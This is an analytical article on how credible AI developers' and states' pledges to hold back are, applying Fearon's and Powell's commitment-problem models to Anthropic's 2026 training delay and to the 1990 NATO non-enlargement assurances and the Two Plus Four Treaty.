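# Credibility of non-deployment and non-expansion pledges between AI developers and states

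## Why a promise to hold back may not be kept

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

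AI companies and governments make many promises to hold back. A *non-deployment pledge* is a promise not to release, field or use a system that the pledger has or could have. A *non-expansion pledge* is a promise not to extend the pledger's capabilities, for example by training a stronger model, or its reach over others. Rivals consider these pledges when making their own plans. A frontier developer (a company training the most capable general AI models) may be willing to wait if it believes that its competitors will wait too, and a government that doubts that a rival will hold back may decide to race.

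A pledge is *credible* when the other side believes it because, when the time comes, the promiser will still have an interest in keeping it or will be unable to break it. Sincerity at the time of the promise is not enough. Most of the theory for judging credibility comes from the study of war and arms control, since states have long had to make promises to one another that no higher court could enforce.

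### Kinds of pledge

Pledges differ in what the promiser gives up. A company that delays training goes without the stronger system, and if it changes its mind, it still has to train the model before it gains anything. Arms control scholars call this delay *breakout time*, the time a violator needs to gain a decisive benefit after the first breach. A company that pledges not to deploy a finished model gives up less, because it can still use the model internally and release it at short notice. Outsiders can check a deployment pledge more easily, though, because they can see a public release, while a training run takes place in a data centre that also does permitted work (an instance of dual use). Pledges about reach concern power over others. A state might promise, for example, not to take in new allies near a rival's border or not to use a technological lead to make demands. The promiser may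 already have everything it needs to break such a pledge, in which case breakout time is close to zero.

The strength of a promise also depends on who makes it and to whom. When a company makes a promise to the public, only customers, staff and investors can punish a breach, and they may not care to. The public may not even have believed the promise. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported that few people trust the AI industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. A company's promise to a state is potentially much stronger, because a government can write it into a law or a licence and fine the company for breaking it. Amodei's essay proposed legislation, including mandatory testing by government agencies or by outside organisations that they license, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported. A company that asks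 for such a law is asking the state to enforce its promise and to hold its competitors to the same terms. When states make promises to each other, no authority above them can enforce those promises in this way.

Finally, pledges differ in form. A unilateral pledge binds its maker whatever others do, while a conditional pledge binds only as long as named others do the same. Amodei's remark, which KTVU also quoted, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely is conditional too, but the condition depends on the company's own opinion, so it counts here as unilateral. In a joint pledge, several parties sign one text. *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*, from *Tom's Hardware*, describes one from September 2026, whose signatories included Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI. Parallel statements are weaker because they don't bind their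 makers to one another. Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace of development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, but none of them owed the others anything as a result. Joint pledges fit best where each party would gladly hold back as long as the rest do, which game theorists call an assurance game. A treaty adds agreed wording, ratification under each country's law and sometimes inspectors, but it doesn't add anyone who can force a great power to comply.

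### The commitment problem

The standard account of why states cannot trust each other's promises begins with a puzzle about war. War destroys lives and property, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end should prefer to settle on roughly those terms without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) puts this into a simple model. Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the prize with probability *p*, and A loses *c*<sub>A</sub> and B loses *c*<sub>B</sub> from the fighting. War is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. Any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> leaves both better off than war does. Because war always involves some loss, such a deal always exists.

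Older arguments attributed war to anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. Fearon accepted this but thought it incomplete, because anarchy also leaves states free to strike a bargain, which would be less destructive than war. He found two mechanisms that could stop rational governments from reaching such a bargain.

One reason is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has reason to exaggerate. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan's leaders knew how good their army had become, and their intelligence service had shown them clearly where Russia was weak in the Far East. The Russians thought Japan would not dare to attack and refused to compromise. Japan could not correct them, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled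 the plan.

The other mechanism is the *commitment problem*, in which a bargain that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and nothing can stop it from doing so. In Fearon's treatment, this happens even though both sides agree about who is stronger, understand each other's motives, and know that both would like to avoid fighting.

Fearon's example is Russia before 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia might well have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an attack while it was still weak. But once Russia had grown stronger, Austria-Hungary would have had to accept a harder Russian policy there, and Russia would have drifted into one whatever its original intentions, so the promise was not worth proposing. Fearon did not claim that this alone caused the First World War, only that it made German leaders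 more willing to risk war. A similar problem arose on a smaller scale in 1939, when Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns thought he would use the islands to press for more. A believable Soviet promise to stop at the islands might have spared both countries a war that neither wanted, but Stalin had no way to make one.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that scholars had relied too heavily on the first mechanism, ignorance of the opponent. If ignorance were the whole problem, learning more about the opponent should make peace more likely, but in the 1930s it made war more likely. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to find out what would satisfy Hitler, and after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became more certain of what he wanted and more certain that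 it would not concede it. Ignorance also fails to explain long civil wars well, because after a few years of fighting each side usually has a fair idea of what the other can do. Powell also considered disputes over things that cannot be divided, which Fearon had listed as a possible third cause of war. Even then, the two sides could avoid the losses of battle by drawing lots, with odds equal to their chances of winning, but they have no way to make the loser accept the result. Powell compared this to arbitration, which saves two firms the expense of a lawsuit only if the loser cannot go to court anyway.

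The two mechanisms call for different remedies. Openness about what each side has and plans can resolve a dispute caused by ignorance. It does much less for a commitment problem, where B may know exactly what A is doing and still fear what A will do next year. *Verification*, or checking that another party is keeping an agreement, helps there only if it reveals a breach early enough for the other side to respond and remove the advantage. Its value therefore depends on breakout time, the time between a breach and the advantage it brings.

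### A power shift in numbers

A *power shift* is a change in relative strength that leaves a party with little to lose by breaking an earlier promise. A worked example with illustrative numbers shows how large the shift has to be before a promise of good behaviour becomes useless.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1 today and 9 over all of the future. If B fights now, it has a 0.5 chance of winning everything. But A is growing stronger, so B's chance will later be only 0.2. A war reduces each side's payoff by 1 whenever it happens.

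If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.

If B waits, A can give it at most the whole of today's prize, worth 1. Later, A will be strong and will offer B just enough to keep it from fighting, which is what B could then expect from a war, 0.2 × 9 − 1 = 0.8. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 to B, less than it expects from attacking now, so B attacks.

The attack destroys 2 out of a total of 10 and leaves each side with 4, and both sides know this beforehand. B attacks because, as Fearon stressed, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, rather than a later invasion.

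Now let A pledge not to grow. If A keeps the pledge, B's chance stays at 0.5, and waiting is worth up to 1 + (0.5 × 9 − 1) = 4.5, which is better than 4. If A breaks it, B is back at 1.8. Writing *q* for the probability that A keeps its word, B should wait only if

4.5*q* + 1.8(1 − *q*) ≥ 4,

which requires *q* to be at least about 0.81. A promise that B thinks more likely than not to hold, say at 0.6 or 0.7, does not prevent the war.

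A loses by this as well. If B fully believed the pledge, A could keep the peace by leaving B with 4 and taking the remaining 6, whereas A gets only 4 from war. The growing side would therefore give up a good deal to be able to bind itself, and its pledge not to expand can be hard to believe even when it is entirely self-interested. Fearon noted that a rising state can have an interest in giving away some of its new strength because it cannot otherwise bind itself. He saw the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory allowed others to gain too, as a way of doing this.

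The figure of 0.81 assumes, as Fearon's model does, that A dictates the terms after the shift and keeps everything saved by avoiding war. Powell instead calculated the most that a rising side could credibly promise. Later A could get 0.8 × 9 − 1 = 6.2 by fighting, so it will never accept less than that, but it might leave B the other 2.8. Waiting is then worth 1 + 2.8 = 3.8 to B, still a little less than 4, so B still attacks when there is no pledge. On these terms, a pledge that keeps the odds even would raise the value of waiting to 6.5, and B would wait if it thought the probability of A keeping the pledge was at least about 0.07. If the two sides split the savings evenly, that threshold is about 0.44. Because the trust B needs varies so much with how it expects to fare in later bargaining, any single number for how much trust an agreement needs should be treated with caution.

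Powell's general condition for the breakdown of bargaining is

*δM*<sub>A</sub>(*t* + 1) − *M*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) > *V* − [*M*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) + *M*<sub>B</sub>(*t*)].

Here *V* is the value of everything in dispute, *M* is what a side could secure by fighting at a given time, and *δ* is the weight both sides put on the next period compared with this one. The left-hand side measures how much A's position improves by waiting, and the right-hand side measures what the two sides would save by not fighting. In the example, A could secure 4 now and 6.2 later, a rise of 2.2, while peace saves 2. Bargaining fails because the rise exceeds the saving by 0.2, which is also the gap between 4 and 3.8.

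Fearon's version of the condition, in which A dictates the terms, is *δp*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *δ*)², where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are A's chances of winning before and after the shift. With *δ* = 0.9, which makes the future worth nine times the present, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.01. (This doesn't match the example exactly because Fearon also discounts the cost of a later war.) B's costs hardly matter in this version because A will later offer B terms only just better than war, so a costlier war makes B's later peace worse by nearly as much as it makes fighting now worse.

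The same arithmetic implies that A need not stop growing entirely. When A dictates the terms, B prefers to wait as long as its later chance of winning stays above about 0.44. On Powell's more generous terms, the threshold is about 0.22. A pledge to limit growth rather than stop it may therefore be enough, provided B can tell whether A is staying within the limit.

The speed of the shift also matters. If B's chance of winning falls to 0.35 for one more period, also worth 1, and only then to 0.2 for a remaining future worth 8, the total decline is the same, but A can now hand over two periods' prizes before it reaches full strength. On the same generous terms, the most B can hope for from waiting becomes 1 + 1 + (8 − 5.4) = 4.6. That is more than B can expect from fighting, so A can offer B enough at every step to prevent an attack. This is why Powell blamed shifts that are both large and rapid,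 and why a promise to slow down can have some value even when nobody believes a promise to stop. But if A dictates the terms at each step, waiting is worth at most 1 + (0.35 × 9 − 1) = 3.15 to B, less than the 4 it can expect from fighting now, and B still attacks at once.

"War" in these models stands for any move that sacrifices something to lock in a share before the chance passes. Powell found the same structure in studies of coups, civil wars, and politicians who use bureaucracy to stop their successors from undoing a policy. A state watching a rival's AI programme might sabotage it or start a crash programme of its own, while a company might drop its own restraint and train the larger model first.

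The example also assumes that what A wants never changes. Real promisers may undergo a *type shift*, a change in what they want, because of new leaders or new temptations. This danger is greatest when a state has gained an AI advantage over all its rivals.

### Tying hands, sinking costs and audiences

If words alone cannot raise B's belief to the required level, A can try to back them with some sacrifice. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces one way of doing so to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used game theory in the 1950s to study how the United States could credibly threaten to fight for distant interests. Schelling answered that a state can tie its own hands, making it impossible or very damaging to back out.

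*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can show that he means what he says. He *ties hands* when he arranges to be penalised if he later breaks a promise, for example by staking his reputation or money on it or by accepting legal liability. He *sinks costs* when he spends money up front that he cannot recover. Fearon's example is mobilising troops, where the money is gone whether or not they fight.

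Under a power shift, a penalty for breaking a promise of restraint has a very different effect from a sacrifice made upfront. In the worked example, A gains 2.7 by breaking its pledge once B's odds have fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, because A can then keep an additional 0.3 × 9 of the future's value. This holds however the two divide the savings from peace. A penalty of 3 that falls on A only if it breaks the pledge removes the temptation. If A instead spends 3 today on a display of good faith, it still gains 2.7 by breaking its word tomorrow. B may learn something about A's motives from the display, and that can be enough if B's doubts are about those motives. The display cannot help in the pure commitment problem, where B already knows A's motives.

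Anthropic's six-week delay combines a sunk cost with some tying of hands. The sunk cost may be heavy. In an essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), posted on the online forum LessWrong, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that did not care about security would be unlikely to give up so much of such a lead, so the delay is some evidence that Anthropic's leaders do care. Once January comes, however, the lost weeks do nothing to stop later training runs. Any tying of hands comes from the company's public statement that the next generation of models required a higher standard, which critics can quote if the company later lowers that standard.

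Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilisation combines the two methods. It sinks costs because troops cost money, and it ties hands because they make victory more likely if war comes. Bluffing is possible in Slantchev's model, which includes both effects, but not in models with only one. It is unclear whether this applies to promises of restraint, because delaying training does not make a later war or race easier to win. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every expensive gesture as proof of sincerity.

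Tying hands often works through *audience costs*, the penalties that voters, staff, customers or other states impose on a leader or company for breaking its word. Fearon mainly had governments' domestic audiences in mind. An AI company's audiences want different things. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, eleven days before Amodei's essay came out, and raised $81 billion according to KTVU. Scripps News described a company under pressure to keep its safety values while managing Wall Street's expectations. Engineers who joined because they care about safety may leave if the company breaks a pledge, and shareholders may sell if keeping it costs too much revenue. If Olson is right that few people trust the industry, a broken promise may surprise hardly anyone and so bring a smaller penalty.

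Most of this theory grew out of the study of threats. A threat is a promise to act, such as "if you invade, we will fight," while an assurance is a promise not to act. Non-deployment and non-expansion pledges are all assurances. Leskelä observed in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that the ability to make credible commitments can stabilise agreements that benefit everyone, but can also make threats more effective. Yet a device that serves one of these purposes can work against the other, as when troops on the border make a threat more believable and an assurance less believable.

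Threats and assurances also differ in timing. A leader has to carry out a threat only if it fails, and then everyone can see on a single day whether the leader acts. An assurance has to be kept every day, indefinitely, and a breach may begin in secret, where audiences cannot punish it. Even if they find out, they may not want to punish it. Voters who would despise a president for backing down from a threat may cheer the same president for taking an advantage that the country had promised to leave alone. Audience costs therefore probably protect assurances less well than they protect threats, unless someone outside is watching and the people at home have their own reasons to want restraint.

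Threats and assurances also depend on each other. A threat to punish a rival for a large training run gives the rival little reason to comply unless it believes that complying will spare it the punishment.

### What four schools of thought predict

Scholars of international relations disagree about which of these forces matters in practice. Their disagreement gives the historical and recent cases something to test.

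**Realists** hold that promises last only as long as the interests behind them. John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist and one of the best-known realists, argues that states seek as much power as they can get because they can never be sure of each other's intentions and have nobody to call for help. On this view, one should not trust any great power's restraint for long, least of all a rising power's. The claim alone is too blunt to test, since it can explain a broken promise by a change in interests and a kept one by supposing that interests had not yet changed. Fearon's and Powell's work makes it more exact by specifying that a promise should hold until a large and rapid shift in power leaves a state with little to lose by breaking it. By the same reasoning, a company will keep a safety pledge until doing so means losing market share.

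**Institutionalists** reply that self-interested parties can keep promises for a long time if they expect to deal with each other again. Robert Keohane argued that international institutions help by spreading information about who complies and by sparing states the work of negotiating every deal afresh. Robert Axelrod studied reciprocity through repeated games in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each might get 3 points a round. A player who cheats gets 5 points once, but the other player then never cooperates again, and both get 1 point a round from then on. Cheating therefore gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round, so a player will keep cooperating if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. Institutionalists therefore expect restraint from parties who meet often and can see each other's actions. Amodei's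 proposal for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the principles of Amodei's essay, is an institutionalist measure.

Reciprocity has a limit, which Fearon illustrated with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and each prefers peace to a gunfight. Reciprocity cannot protect them, however long they expect to live in the same town, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate. In his formal version, no peaceful division of the prize is self-enforcing if attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war (with the prize again worth 1). Fearon doubted that real states often face so extreme a case, and thought that first-strike advantages mostly make other causes of war worse. AI pledges would face the same problem if one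 breach could bring a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. The institutionalist argument would then lose its main support, reciprocity, where the stakes are highest.

Scholars of **domestic politics** expect pledges to hold when they come from governments that answer to voters and courts, or from companies that answer to regulators or to staff who can walk out. Courts can enforce a statute, legislators can refuse money, and an opposition can publicise a breach. Domestic politics can also weaken a promise. A new government may not feel bound by the last one's word, and Powell described how rival factions that cannot make credible deals with each other about dividing power at home may end up in a foreign war that a united country would have avoided.

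**Constructivists** question the other three schools' assumption that actors know what they want and then work out whether the promise serves it. They argue that norms, meaning shared ideas of what is proper, can change what actors want. Audie Klotz made such an argument about racial equality and American sanctions against South Africa in *Norms Reconstituting Interests* (1995). If a norm against some weapon or use of AI takes hold, breaking the pledge is no longer tempting. Constructivists expect this mostly from professions and governments that have come to see restraint as part of their identity. The view is difficult to test because one can always say after a kept promise that the actor's wants had changed. The best evidence would be an actor that kept its promise when it could have profited from breaking it without anyone else noticing.

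| School | A pledge holds while | Most believable from | A case that would count against the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | keeping it serves the promiser's power or profit | parties whose relative strength is stable | a pledge kept for years after a breach had become cheap and profitable |
| Institutionalism | the parties will deal again, can see breaches and can answer them | long-term partners under monitoring | a breach despite good monitoring and a valuable future relationship |
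| Domestic politics | voters, staff, courts or investors punish a breach | governments and companies that answer to audiences who want restraint | a public breach at no cost at home, or a lasting pledge from a leader who answers to nobody |
| Constructivism | the promiser thinks a breach wrong or unthinkable | professions and states that have made the norm their own | a breach as soon as it pays, by a party that had professed the norm sincerely |

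Many pledges will fit every row. When the promiser gives up nothing by holding back, all four schools expect the promise to survive, so years of compliance are little evidence of whether a promise that required a large sacrifice would be kept. The informative cases are those in which keeping the promise came to require a greater sacrifice after it was made, for example because the promiser grew stronger, a competitor caught up, or a customer offered a large contract for the forbidden use. It also helps to know who could have detected a breach. A promise kept at great sacrifice under close inspection supports the institutionalists and perhaps the scholars of domestic politics. If no one could have detected a breach, anyone but a constructivist would find it harder to explain why the promise was kept.

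## NATO enlargement and the 1990 treaty on Germany

In 1990 the Soviet Union agreed that East and West Germany could reunite inside NATO, the military alliance led by the United States. During the negotiations that February, the American secretary of state, James Baker, assured the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in conversation that NATO would not move east. In September six governments signed a treaty that keeps foreign troops and nuclear weapons out of the former East Germany. The Soviet Union collapsed at the end of 1991, so the balance of power shifted soon after both promises were made. NATO has since admitted sixteen more countries, including all the allies the Soviet Union still had in Eastern Europe in 1990, but no foreign army has set up a base in eastern Germany.

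### What Baker told Gorbachev

Gorbachev had a lot to bargain with at the start of 1990 because Soviet troops were still in East Germany and the Soviet Union, like the United States, Britain and France, retained legal rights over Germany from the end of the Second World War. Western governments needed something to offer him. In late January Hans-Dietrich Genscher, West Germany's foreign minister, proposed in a speech at Tutzing that a united Germany should belong to NATO but that NATO's jurisdiction should not extend to its eastern part. According to Kramer's *The Myth of a No-NATO-Enlargement Pledge to Russia* (2009), Genscher had not cleared the speech with Chancellor Helmut Kohl. James Baker, the US secretary of state, still took the idea to Moscow.

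The American and Soviet governments both kept records of Baker's meeting with Gorbachev on 9 February 1990. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1990), Baker told Gorbachev that if American troops stayed in a Germany that belonged to NATO, the alliance would not extend "one inch to the east". He admitted that the Germans had not agreed to this and suggested that the two German states and the four powers discuss it. Later he asked whether Gorbachev would prefer a united Germany outside NATO with no American troops, or one tied to NATO, with assurances that NATO's jurisdiction would not move eastward. Gorbachev called Baker's approach realistic but asked him not to press for a "bottom line". The State Department blacked out much of Gorbachev's side of the conversation before releasing the document.

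The Soviet record, the Gorbachev Foundation's *Record of Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and James Baker, February 9, 1990* (1990), quotes Gorbachev as saying that "a broadening of the NATO zone is not acceptable" and Baker as replying, "We agree with that." Baker's reply does not appear in the released parts of the American record. There is little doubt that Gorbachev made his remark, because Baker repeated it almost word for word in a letter to Kohl, which Kramer quotes. The editors who published the Soviet record noted, with some surprise, that Gorbachev never asked for a written pledge.

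Washington began to drop Baker's formula almost at once. Some officials doubted that an alliance could have jurisdiction over only part of a member state. On the same day as the Moscow meeting, President George H. W. Bush wrote to Kohl about a "special military status" for East German territory, meaning that NATO would defend all of Germany but treat the east differently. According to the West German record of their meeting on 10 February, Kohl told Gorbachev that NATO must not extend its sphere to East Germany. In the Soviet record, he mentioned NATO's "sphere of its activity" but named no territory. Two weeks later Bush persuaded Kohl to adopt the new American wording.

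Gorbachev kept opposing German membership of NATO until July. By then Baker had brought him nine assurances, including ones on force cuts and Germany's renunciation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and West Germany was ready to pay large sums. Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, later recalled that "we were trying to bribe the Soviets out of Germany" (quoted in Kramer). For the Soviet Union, money was more secure than a promise of restraint because the West could not take back what it had already paid, while Moscow would have little power to enforce Western promises once its troops had gone home.

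### Whether the assurance covered Eastern Europe

Kramer argues that Baker and Kohl were talking only about East Germany. In February 1990 nearly everyone expected the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, to survive. When Gorbachev discussed Germany with ten advisers on 26 January, none of them raised the possibility that Poland or Hungary might join NATO. Hungary's foreign minister, Gyula Horn, was the first East European official even to suggest closer ties with NATO, on 20 February, after the Moscow talks. On this account, Baker could not have promised to keep Hungary out of NATO, because neither he nor Gorbachev had considered that it might join.

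But Baker's words had no such limit. According to the Soviet record, he told Gorbachev that other European countries, as well as the Soviet Union, needed a guarantee that NATO would not move east. A pledge that NATO would not advance an inch beyond West Germany would also seem to rule out admitting Poland, which lies on the far side of East Germany. When Kramer quotes Gorbachev's remark about the NATO zone, he adds "to the GDR" (East Germany) in square brackets, but those words appear nowhere in the Soviet record. Kramer may well be right about what Gorbachev meant, but that is the point in dispute.

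The historian Mary Sarotte takes a position in between. *Deal or No Deal* (Shifrinson, 2016) quotes her as writing that Gorbachev "never got the West to promise that it would freeze NATO's borders". But she and others think that Western leaders briefly discussed an offer that may have applied to Eastern Europe, then withdrew it, and that Soviet leaders may have believed they had a deal.

Shifrinson goes further. He found that American officials repeated informal assurances against expansion through the spring, summer and autumn of 1990, and told Soviet leaders that Europe's new security order would include the Soviet Union, while the United States was seeking a free hand in Europe. He concludes that later enlargement violated the "spirit" of the negotiations, although the two sides never made a formal deal. Trachtenberg (2021), in *The United States and the NATO Non-extension Assurances of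 1990*, agrees that Russian leaders did not invent the claim that assurances were given, but does not think the Americans meant to mislead anyone. Savranskaya and Blanton (2017), in *NATO Expansion*, describe "a cascade of assurances about Soviet security" that went well beyond East Germany. A paper from Germany's Federal Academy for Security Policy (BAKS, 2018) disputed their reading and pointed out that their main evidence was Baker's talks of 9 February.

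Gorbachev's testimony supports both sides. According to a report on the Gorbachev Foundation's website, he told the German newspaper *Bild* that Western powers had pledged that NATO "would not move a centimeter to the east". In 2014 an interviewer asked him why he had not insisted on putting Baker's promise into law, and he answered that NATO expansion "was not discussed at all", as Steven Pifer reported for Brookings (2014). A month later, in an article that the Gorbachev Foundation (2014) reposted, he again denied that anyone had discussed it but complained that what followed had "violated the spirit of the agreements". The two 2014 statements are consistent if he meant that nobody had mentioned new members because both alliances were supposed to become political bodies, but the *Bild* interview is harder to reconcile with them.

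Historians who have read the records of all sides still disagree about the spoken assurance, and for credibility that matters more than which of them is right. Because the assurance had no agreed scope, a Russian official could sincerely believe that it stood in the way when Poland later applied to join NATO, and an American official could just as sincerely disagree. In his exchange with Shifrinson, *NATO Non-expansion and German Reunification* (Maass and Shifrinson 2017), Richard Maass accepted that there was substantial evidence of an American offer but warned that this does not settle whether enlargement caused Russia's later conduct or wronged Russia.

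### Article 5(3) and the word "deployed"

The two German states and the four powers put the promise about East German territory in writing on 12 September 1990, when they signed the Two Plus Four Treaty (official British text: Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Treaty on the Final Settlement with respect to Germany*, 1991). Under Article 4, Soviet forces were to leave by the end of 1994. Until they had gone, Article 5(1) allowed only German territorial defence units outside NATO's command structure to be based in the east. During that period, the Soviet Union had soldiers there who could see whether the West was complying, and it could delay their departure if it was not.

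Article 5(3) governs the period since then and has no end date. German units assigned to NATO may be stationed in the east, but without carriers for nuclear weapons. Foreign armed forces, nuclear weapons and their carriers "will not be stationed in that part of Germany or deployed there". Most of these limits are easy to check, because a foreign brigade needs barracks and local residents would notice it. The rule on nuclear carriers is looser. It permits systems that can carry both conventional and nuclear weapons, as long as Germany equips them for conventional use in the east and designates them only for that. An observer cannot tell from an aircraft alone whether Germany is complying.

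Disagreement over the meaning of "deployed" nearly delayed the signing. The ministers met privately and settled the meaning in an agreed minute before holding their formal session, according to the US State Department's *September 12 Two-plus Four Ministerial in Moscow*. Under the minute, the German government decides any question about how the word applies, and must do so "in a reasonable and responsible way", taking account of every party's security interests. So if American troops crossed into eastern Germany for a short exercise, Germany would judge whether that counted as deployment. Letting a state interpret its own promise usually weakens the promise, but here Germany's discretion covers one word, and the other parties agreed to it in advance.

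At the same meeting, the French foreign minister, Roland Dumas, asked for the minutes to record France's satisfaction that the document was a treaty and that international law would govern its application. The Soviet minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to include Dumas's statement in the Soviet minutes. Nobody asked for an equivalent promise about Poland or Hungary. Article 6 leaves Germany free to belong to alliances, and the treaty has no provision on other countries joining one.

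### Enlargement and the Founding Act

Eastern European governments soon wanted more protection than a disintegrating Warsaw Pact could give them. When they approached NATO more seriously in 1991, Kramer writes, its members tried to discourage them. By 1994 President Bill Clinton was trying both to enlarge the alliance and to build a partnership with Russia. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, publicly warned him of a "cold peace" at a summit in Budapest that December. The National Security Archive (2021), a research institute in Washington, attributes the outburst partly to domestic politics in Russia and the United States.

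Russia then tried to limit what NATO could do in the new member states. The result was the *Founding Act on Mutual Relations, Cooperation and Security*, a political commitment rather than a treaty, which NATO and Russia signed in Paris on 27 May 1997. The Independent reported at the time that Russian negotiators had fought for a pledge that NATO would not place nuclear weapons or foreign conventional forces in those states. NATO refused to promise "never" on nuclear weapons. It agreed instead to repeat two statements it had already made on its own, in December 1996 and March 1997, as NATO's summary explains.

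In the nuclear statement, the allies declare that they have "no intention, no plan and no reason" to deploy nuclear weapons on new members' territory and do not foresee any need to. This describes their intentions in 1997, so they could change their minds later without having lied. The statement on troops has more qualifications. In "the current and foreseeable security environment", NATO will rely on reinforcement rather than on "additional permanent stationing of substantial combat forces". Russia undertook to show "similar restraint" in its own deployments, which made the troop pledge partly conditional on Russian behaviour. The parties did not define "substantial" or name anyone to decide when the environment had changed. The 1990 treaty was far more exact about the German armed forces, requiring them to shrink to 370,000 within three to four years.

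The Founding Act did not restrict enlargement. Russia accepted that it had no veto over NATO's decisions and that every state has an "inherent right" to choose how to protect itself. The act also refers to "new members". Russia was weak in 1997 and may have felt it had no better choice, but its signature makes it harder to argue that enlargement itself breached a settled bargain.

The Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland joined NATO in 1999. Seven more countries followed in 2004, including Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had belonged to the Soviet Union until 1991. Another six have joined since, most recently Finland in 2023 and Sweden in 2024.

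The troop pledge began to weaken after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. From 2017, NATO placed battle groups in Poland and the Baltic states but rotated the soldiers so that it could still claim not to have stationed them permanently. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, NATO members became less careful to avoid permanent stationing, and in 2025 Germany formally set up a brigade in Lithuania that it intends to keep there. NATO governments can reply that the security environment of 1997 no longer exists, and they have a good case based on the wording of the act. As far as is publicly known, NATO has not moved nuclear weapons to any of the new members. Lozo (2026) notes in *Russia's history myths unmasked* that the act may officially still be in effect.

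### The Rostock headquarters

On 21 October 2024 Germany opened a naval headquarters in the eastern port of Rostock to coordinate allied activity in the Baltic (DW, *Germany inaugurates new naval HQ on the Baltic Sea*, 2024). The next day Russia summoned the German ambassador. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *The summoning of the FRG ambassador to the Foreign Ministry* (2024) called the headquarters a "gross violation of the spirit and letter" of the Two Plus Four Treaty. According to VOA, which rated the claim misleading, Russia based it on Article 5(3).

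Lambsdorff answered that the treaty expressly permits Germany to assign its own forces to NATO structures, and that the foreigners at Rostock were only "exchange and liaison officers", according to The European Conservative's *Moscow Accuses Berlin of Violating Treaty With Placement of New Naval Base*. He is plainly right about the German staff, but the foreign officers are a harder question. Engelsberg Ideas' *Germany stands by the rule of law in the Baltic* reports that Poland, Sweden and ten other NATO countries contribute to a staff of 180. Article 5(3) has no exception for liaison officers. The agreed minute gives Germany the final decision only on the word "deployed", and people who work at a headquarters all year are more naturally "stationed" there. On the other hand, a few officers inside a German command are not obviously "foreign armed forces", and nobody has based a foreign fighting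 unit in the city.

German critics suspect that the government is gradually weakening the treaty. Klaus, in *Rostock und der Zwei-Plus-Vier-Vertrag*, describes a creeping reinterpretation and notes that *Der Spiegel* first called Rostock a NATO headquarters, then corrected this to a national one. The correction can also count as evidence that the treaty still matters. Thirty-four years after the signing, when relations with Russia had broken down, Germany still took care to keep the command national and to explain why it was legal. Russia could cite a particular clause, and Germany had to address it. But the treaty provides no court or arbitrator to hear Russia's complaint.

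### Why Article 5(3) lasted longer

The two promises of 1990 differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. The Founding Act helps a little because it contains two NATO pledges that had different outcomes.

| Pledge | Form | Main room for dispute | Incentive to break it later | State now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken assurance, February 1990 | Conversation | Whether it covered anything beyond East Germany | High, once Eastern European states asked to join | NATO has doubled its membership |
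| Article 5(3), September 1990 | Treaty | "Deployed", and the status of liaison officers | Low | Kept, with a dispute over Rostock |
| Founding Act on nuclear weapons, 1997 | Political statement | Intentions can change | Fairly low so far | Kept, as far as is publicly known |
| Founding Act on troops, 1997 | Political statement | "Substantial", "permanent" and the security environment | High after 2014 | Largely set aside |

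Putting a pledge in writing did not guarantee that it would last. The two Founding Act pledges were made by the same parties on the same date, but only the troop pledge lapsed. It was the one that Russia's attacks on Ukraine made hard to keep, though it also had the easier escape clause, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attacks. The INF Treaty, covered in the next section, banned a class of missiles and provided for inspections, but it also collapsed. The text of Article 5(3) did narrow what the parties could argue about. Nobody disputes that the ban covers Rostock, though the parties can dispute the status of some officers there.

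The spoken assurance against NATO enlargement failed because the parties had never agreed on what would count as a breach. Visibility does not explain why it failed while the treaty's limits on foreign troops in eastern Germany held. Countries join NATO publicly after their parliaments vote, so Russia could observe enlargement at least as easily as a foreign barracks in Saxony.

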